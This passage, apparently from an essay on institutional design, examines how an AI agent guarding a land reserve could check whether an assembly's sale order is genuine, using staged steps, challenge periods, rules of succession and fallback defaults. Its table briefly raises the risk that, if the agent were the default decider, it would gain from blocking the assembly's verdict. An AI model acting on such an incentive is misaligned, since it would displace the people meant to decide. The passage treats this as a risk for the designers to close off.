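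According to *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), Wald's test can get stuck between its thresholds if the evidence is poor. A deadline solves this but can lower the evidence needed to act as time runs out. In a ten-round example in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), that requirement stays roughly constant for six rounds and then falls because waiting becomes less useful. The agent's threshold would similarly drop from 99.9 to 99 per cent once there was no time left to send the inspector. A forger who knew this would deliver the order on the last afternoon. The founders can avoid the problem by counting the checking period from the day an order arrives.

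### Carrying out the order in steps

The agent can carry out the order one step at a time. Each step has its own losses and therefore its own threshold, as in this example.

| Step | Loss if the order is forged | Loss from withholding the step if it is genuine | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertise the sale | $100,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| Lease the land for a year | $900,000 | $100,000 | 90% |
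| Transfer ownership | $99 million | $1 million | 99% |

With one confirmation, the agent can advertise the sale and lease the land while it looks for more witnesses. But some steps are harder to reverse than they look. A tenant can cut down a forest in a year, so the lease would have to forbid logging.

The founders can also require a *challenge period*, a fixed time during which the assembly can object before the agent acts. Suppose the real assembly has a 90 per cent chance of noticing a forged order and objecting within 90 days, while a genuine order has only a 1 per cent chance of drawing a valid objection. If nobody objects, the odds that the order is genuine rise by a factor of 9.9, which raises the agent's confidence from 95 to 99.5 per cent and makes up for the two missing witnesses. But like the waiting period for new keys, a challenge period doesn't help if a forger controls the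 agent's connection. The year's delay suggested earlier as protection against coercion could also serve as a challenge period.

A genuine assembly may be in a hurry. Perhaps it voted to sell because the town needs money after a flood, or the buyer's offer lapses in 60 days. If delay costs $10,000 a day, a 90-day wait costs $900,000, almost as much as refusing the order. The founders could let the assembly shorten the wait, but a forger will claim an emergency too, so the assembly should have to provide more witnesses and signatures for a shorter wait, however good its reasons.

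Selling a tenth of the land each month would limit the damage from a forgery discovered in the second month to a fifth of the reserve. However, a buyer who wants all of it will pay less for a tenth with no guarantee of the rest. Kaplow argues that when court cases have several stages, people who did nothing wrong still pay for each stage, and the prospect can discourage them from doing useful things. An assembly that expected years of challenges might likewise decide that a verdict wasn't worth the trouble.

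### When no verdict comes

By 2085 the agent may have received no order. The assembly might still be debating, have lost its keys, or no longer exist, or someone might be blocking its messages. From a remote building, the agent could not tell which of these had happened.

British nuclear submarines have a procedure for a similar situation. Each carries a sealed letter from the prime minister with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. Under the 1983 procedure, after four hours of silence from all British naval communications, the commander could open a different letter, which set out the conditions for opening the prime minister's. Silence alone therefore led only to further checks.

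Trust law allows more time. Under a Maryland statute reproduced by PocketLaw, a trustee's position becomes vacant if nobody can locate the trustee for 120 consecutive days. The founders could similarly have the agent start a search after a year of silence. If the clause then tells the agent to sell, it should be as sure that no verdict is coming as it would have to be that an order was genuine before obeying it, because anyone who wanted the sale would have a reason to fake the assembly's disappearance.

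While a verdict's authenticity is in doubt, the agent needs to know what it may do. The law firm Ogier describes a Jersey case about a trust for some 180 employees, former employees and relatives. The trustee resigned in 2015, and in 2016 the company that was supposed to appoint a replacement dissolved. The trustee was still responsible for the assets but couldn't use its powers until a court reappointed it. An agent in this position could protect the assets, for example by putting out a fire or repairing a fence, but couldn't sell or lease them.

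### When the named body no longer exists

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 to the town of Boston for loans to young men. The town's selectmen, then nine in number, and the ministers of its oldest Episcopalian, Congregational and Presbyterian churches were to manage the fund. After a hundred years, the managers were to spend most of it on public works and invest the rest for another century.

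Boston became a city in 1822 and abolished its selectmen. The mayor and aldermen, and later the aldermen alone, took their place on the board. Nobody objected until it was time to spend the money, about eighty years later. In May 1902 eleven aldermen outvoted two ministers and two other aldermen over the purchase of some land. In *City of Boston v. Doyle* (1903), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court declared the vote void because the aldermen had never legally succeeded the selectmen. The long absence of objections did not give them the right to act.

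An agent that looked for signs of recognition would probably have obeyed the aldermen. They had held the position for decades, but people had little reason to challenge them while nothing important was at stake. The founders should therefore require any successor to the assembly to have a court confirm its status soon after it takes over, rather than wait until 2080.

The judges then tried to follow Franklin's general purpose. They concluded that he had chosen the selectmen as capable and representative citizens, so the court would appoint nine such people, including the mayor. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *City of Boston v. Curley* (1931) records that the new board took office in 1904. It also held that a later law letting the mayor appoint members of city boards did not apply to Franklin's managers.

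In 1903 the court also had to decide which churches Franklin meant. King's Chapel was no longer Episcopalian, so Christ Church took its place. First Church, identified in the case with the Unitarian side of a later split, still counted as Congregational because the word mainly described how a church governed itself. The agent could face a similar question if the assembly changed its name, voters or procedures, so the clause should specify which of these must stay the same for it to count as the same assembly.

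Someone who takes over a body's property doesn't necessarily inherit its right to decide. Maitland Chambers' *Mettoy Pension Trustees Ltd v Evans & Ors (1989)* summarises an English case in which the court held that neither the receivers nor the liquidator of a failed company could exercise the trustees' discretion over surplus money in its pension scheme. By the same reasoning, a company that bought the assembly's building and took on its staff would not acquire the assembly's vote.

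The agent can't appoint a new assembly as the Massachusetts judges appointed new managers, because it lacks their authority and would be choosing who decides its own goal. The clause should instead name successors in order, as trust statutes do. Arizona State Legislature's *14-10704. Vacancy in trusteeship; appointment of successor* fills a vacancy in a charitable trust with the successor named in the trust's terms, then with someone chosen by the charities those terms name as recipients, and finally with someone a court appoints. For the reserve, the second and third successors could be a body the town elects and one a court appoints. If two bodies claimed the same place in the order and the agent couldn't tell which was right, it would go on guarding the land.

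### Defaults and the people who benefit from them

The founders may also want an outcome that needs no successor. A Washington State statute covers property that someone had the power to give away but never did. The property goes where the document's default directs, if there is one. If not, it goes to the permitted recipients if the document limits who they are, and otherwise returns to the donor or the donor's successors. But every default gives someone a reason to block the verdict.

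| What happens if no verdict comes | Who may gain from blocking it |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps guarding the reserve | Opponents of a sale |
| The agent sells on a fixed date | The mining company |
| The land returns to the founders' heirs | The heirs |
| A named substitute decides | Anyone with more influence over the substitute than over the assembly |
| The agent decides | The agent |

Suppose a sale is worth $10 million to the company and the assembly is 30 per cent likely to approve one. If the default is to sell, blocking the verdict raises the chance of a sale from 30 to 100 per cent, which is worth $7 million to the company. If the default is to keep the reserve, the company gains nothing by blocking, but opponents who value the reserve at $10 million gain $3 million by removing the 30 per cent chance of losing it. A lottery with a 30 per cent chance of a sale would give neither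 side an expected gain from blocking, but nobody in 2030 can know the right odds.

Someone who blocks the assembly's vote also has little to gain if the decision passes to a substitute that would probably decide the same way, such as a jury of townspeople chosen by lot. A distant court or a single official might decide very differently, which would make blocking the vote more tempting to anyone who expected to lose it.

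With an expiry date, a blocker knows how long to hold out, but without one the agent might wait centuries for an assembly that no longer exists. The founders could let any five officers extend the deadline by a year, up to a fixed limit. If ten of the fifteen officers must sign a verdict, a blocker can prevent one by stopping six, but would have to stop eleven to prevent an extension as well.

The founders could also keep the default secret, so that nobody could be sure that blocking the verdict would help them. Only the prime minister who writes the submarine letters knows what they say, and each new prime minister replaces them. Similarly, the assembly's members could vote by encrypted ballot every five years on what should happen if no verdict comes. Trustees would decrypt and count the latest ballots only if the deadline passed without a verdict. People might still guess the result from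 the debates. The trustees might also lose their keys, so the clause would need a simple fallback, such as continuing to guard the land.
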